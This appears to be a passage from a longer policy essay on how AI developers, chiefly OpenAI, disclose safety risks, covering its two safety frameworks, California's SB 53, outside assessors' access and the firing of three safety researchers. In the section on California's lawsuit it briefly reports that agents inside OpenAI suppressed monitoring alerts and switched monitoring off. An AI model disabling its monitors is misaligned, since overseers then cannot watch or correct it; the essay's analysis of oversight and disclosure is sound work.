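
### Stock wording in warnings to investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports since 2005. Many of these warnings would fit almost any company in the same business. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The reports also became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. Risk warnings were one of three topics that accounted for nearly all the growth.

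Lawyers' caution may make disclosures more guarded, but evidence from around 2005 suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can also improve them. A 1995 law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over failed forecasts if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found that while risk warnings were voluntary, the companies most likely to be sued gave more of them, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. After the warnings became compulsory, the other companies largely caught up.

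This differs from what happened at General Motors because the companies faced different kinds of lawsuit. Investors sue when a company failed to warn of a danger, so its lawyers want the warning included. Lawyers worried about accident victims' claims would rather an engineer's email about a danger had never been written, because it can show that the company knew and did nothing. AI developers face both kinds of lawsuit, so they have reason to warn investors of a possible catastrophe while discouraging a tester from criticising a particular test.

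Specific warnings are more useful to readers than general ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, counted the names, places, dates and amounts in companies' risk warnings. When reports contained more of these details, investors reacted more strongly and analysts were better able to judge how risky the company was.

Even stock wording can be informative when it changes. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared each company's reports with its previous ones. Shares in companies that had changed their text went on to do worse than shares in those that hadn't, by up to 1.88 percentage points a month, and changes to the risk section predicted returns especially well. Investors apparently weren't reading closely enough to notice. AI companies' documents are worth comparing in the same way, and this is fairly easy for OpenAI because it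 has published two frameworks on much the same subject.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers the company's legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* also includes practices that OpenAI says "go beyond current legal requirements".

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Firmer version |
|---|---|---|---|
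| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Legal |
| Manipulation of the public | Not a tracked risk | A listed risk, though without finished tiers | Legal, slightly |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two defined levels | Part of "loss of control", with no measure of its own | Company |
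| Safeguards | Depend on the level; at the top level, development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | "Appropriate" ones, with no list for each tier | Company |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Includes significant new agents | Included "in some cases", for the risk of evading oversight | Company |
| A rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own requirements, on certain conditions | No such exception | Legal |
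| Changes to the document | Review at least once a year | The same, with reasons for major changes published within 30 days | Legal |

The legal version is firmer mostly where the law or the EU code supplied the content. The figures of 50 deaths, a billion dollars and 30 days all come from SB 53. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the first Preparedness Framework covered persuasion. The 2025 version dropped it, and the legal version covers manipulation again because it is on the EU code's list of risks.

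The legal version is vaguer where the law left the content to the company. In the 2025 framework, a model reaches the lower level for AI research when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. That threshold is hard to measure, but critics could dispute whether a model had met it, and the legal framework has no equivalent. It also has nothing like the 2025 framework's sentence about safeguards for models with high cyber risk, which the Midas Project in February accused OpenAI of breaking. That complaint may well have led a cautious lawyer to leave the sentence out, but it might also be missing because the document was written to match two statutes.

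Some of the vagueness is older than the legal duty. Both documents say, in almost identical sentences, that OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" based on "the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both also say that OpenAI sets certain scores in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed a threshold, but neither gives the scores. Heron's developer would be doing the same if it disclosed that it had a limit but left out the "six exercises".

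OpenAI also describes the legal framework as the complete framework that California requires, but as the public summary of a separate framework under the EU code. Europe's AI Office can therefore see the fuller text, which may contain the missing detail, while Californians have only the summary. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not violated the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, although the state could still call the promise misleading.

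A study of how SB 53 affected disclosure could follow Hansen and his co-authors and compare the largest developers with smaller ones that have lighter duties, over the same two years. The Transparency Index's December 2025 edition could provide the starting point. But so few companies train the largest models that one unusual company could change the result. Comparing OpenAI's model reports from before and after the act took effect on 1 January 2026 would reveal less, because the later models are far more capable and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI reasons unrelated to the act to publish more.

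### When a company's candour turns up in a lawsuit

California's lawsuit against OpenAI quotes some of the company's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

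However, Bonta's main complaint about what OpenAI published concerns its reassurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public, and the company's admissions help to show that the reassurances were false. A company that published the same admissions without promising strict controls would be harder to accuse of deception, although it could still face his separate public nuisance claim.

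A sensible lawyer would therefore cut the reassurances first, though a frightened one might cut the admissions of failure too. OpenAI still published figures on its models' progress in the weeks after Bonta sued. But those figures didn't disclose a failed safeguard, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI will write about the next failure.

### Three readers, three versions

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, a regulator gets a fuller text, and an independent assessor sees everything and reports whether the summary is fair. The EU code already provides for the first two tiers.

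The public summary for Heron might report that the model failed 29 of 30 exercises, with a hundred attempts at six of them and ten at the rest. The regulator's version would include the tester's objection and descriptions of the exercises, which could help criminals if published. The assessor would read the logs, talk to the tester and publish a short statement: "The summary is accurate, but it omits a written objection that we consider important." Readers would then know to ask about the objection, without learning how to attack a water company.

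The assessor's statement also makes omissions riskier for the developer. If Heron's developer leaves out the objection today, probably nobody will notice, but an assessor's statement would reveal the omission. The developer may then decide that it is less embarrassing to describe the objection and answer it. The water company's lawyers would read the assessor's statement too, so tiering reduces the developer's reasons for caution without removing them.

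All this depends on whether the assessor can choose what to read and can publish a verdict the developer dislikes. In earlier outside tests, the developer often controlled what was published. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI about outside tests of its o3 model. OpenAI said that it reports assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

### What METR had to take out

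In 2025 METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone could retrain such a model for harmful purposes, so OpenAI had tried this itself as part of its testing. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's figures add up to eight, and METR counted one of the six urgent recommendations as only partly addressed.

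METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for judging a model's level of dangerous capability to be "High". OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them.

A confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its review. METR says in a footnote that this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit. In the passage about the missing criteria, METR had referred to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because the company treats its drafts as confidential.

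A company can have good reasons to keep drafts private, since people write more freely that way. But changes between drafts are the best evidence of whether somebody removed an awkward detail, and this edit concerned the thresholds that METR thought were unclear. Readers know about the edit only because METR was able to mention it.

The approval rule continued after SB 53. METR (2026) reported in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had given it a version without the usual restrictions and access to the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the post, so METR could not decide alone what the public would read.

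### The terms OpenAI gave its assessors in November

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 go further. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

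Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions or make them harder for readers to assess. SB 53 has a similar rule for documents that companies write about themselves, but here an outside organisation explains the redactions.

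Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi, are stricter about what employees say in conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned that way only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

Suppose Heron's developer had such an agreement, and the tester told Apollo over lunch that ten attempts were too few. Apollo could run a hundred attempts and publish the result. If it lacked the time, it would have to ask the developer to confirm the tester's statement, and the developer's lawyers would treat the confirmation as an official admission, which it would be. If they refused, Apollo could report that the developer had declined to confirm a statement relevant to its conclusions. Readers could learn something from a single refusal, but if there were twenty, most of them over trivial points, they would find it hard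 to pick out the one that mattered.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before the findings appear. This is normal practice for security flaws, which criminals could exploit before they are fixed. It makes less sense for a finding that a safety argument was wrong, because nobody can exploit that finding and people may want to know about it before the release.

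Access is the weakest part of the arrangement. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give assessors employee-like access. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

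The terms also vary a lot between assessors. Transluce is especially relevant here because it will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, but it has only six weeks and cannot publish results about models used solely inside the company. METR will study a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote is narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions described in the article come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

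As thezvi points out, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. So none can yet serve, in a tiered system, as the assessor who compares the company's whole public account with its files.

OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no set standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and request official statements about what they had learned informally. Full access is also of little use without enough time. When two METR staff and an outside colleague investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

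### The dismissal of three researchers

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about contact with outside reviewers. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, according to Mediafax. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said the three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, via KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not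 publish details.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

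Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have proof but be unable to publish it for legal or privacy reasons, as thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. METR declined to comment. Either way, colleagues who read these accounts can't tell which message or document got the three researchers into trouble. A careful employee who is unsure what is allowed will probably tell an assessor less than the company would have permitted.

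The three wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, asking the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The approved list in Apollo's agreement is at least clear. If Heron's tester were on such a list, she could say that ten attempts were too few without guessing whether she was allowed to. If she weren't on it, the assessor would have to tell her employer before hearing her out.
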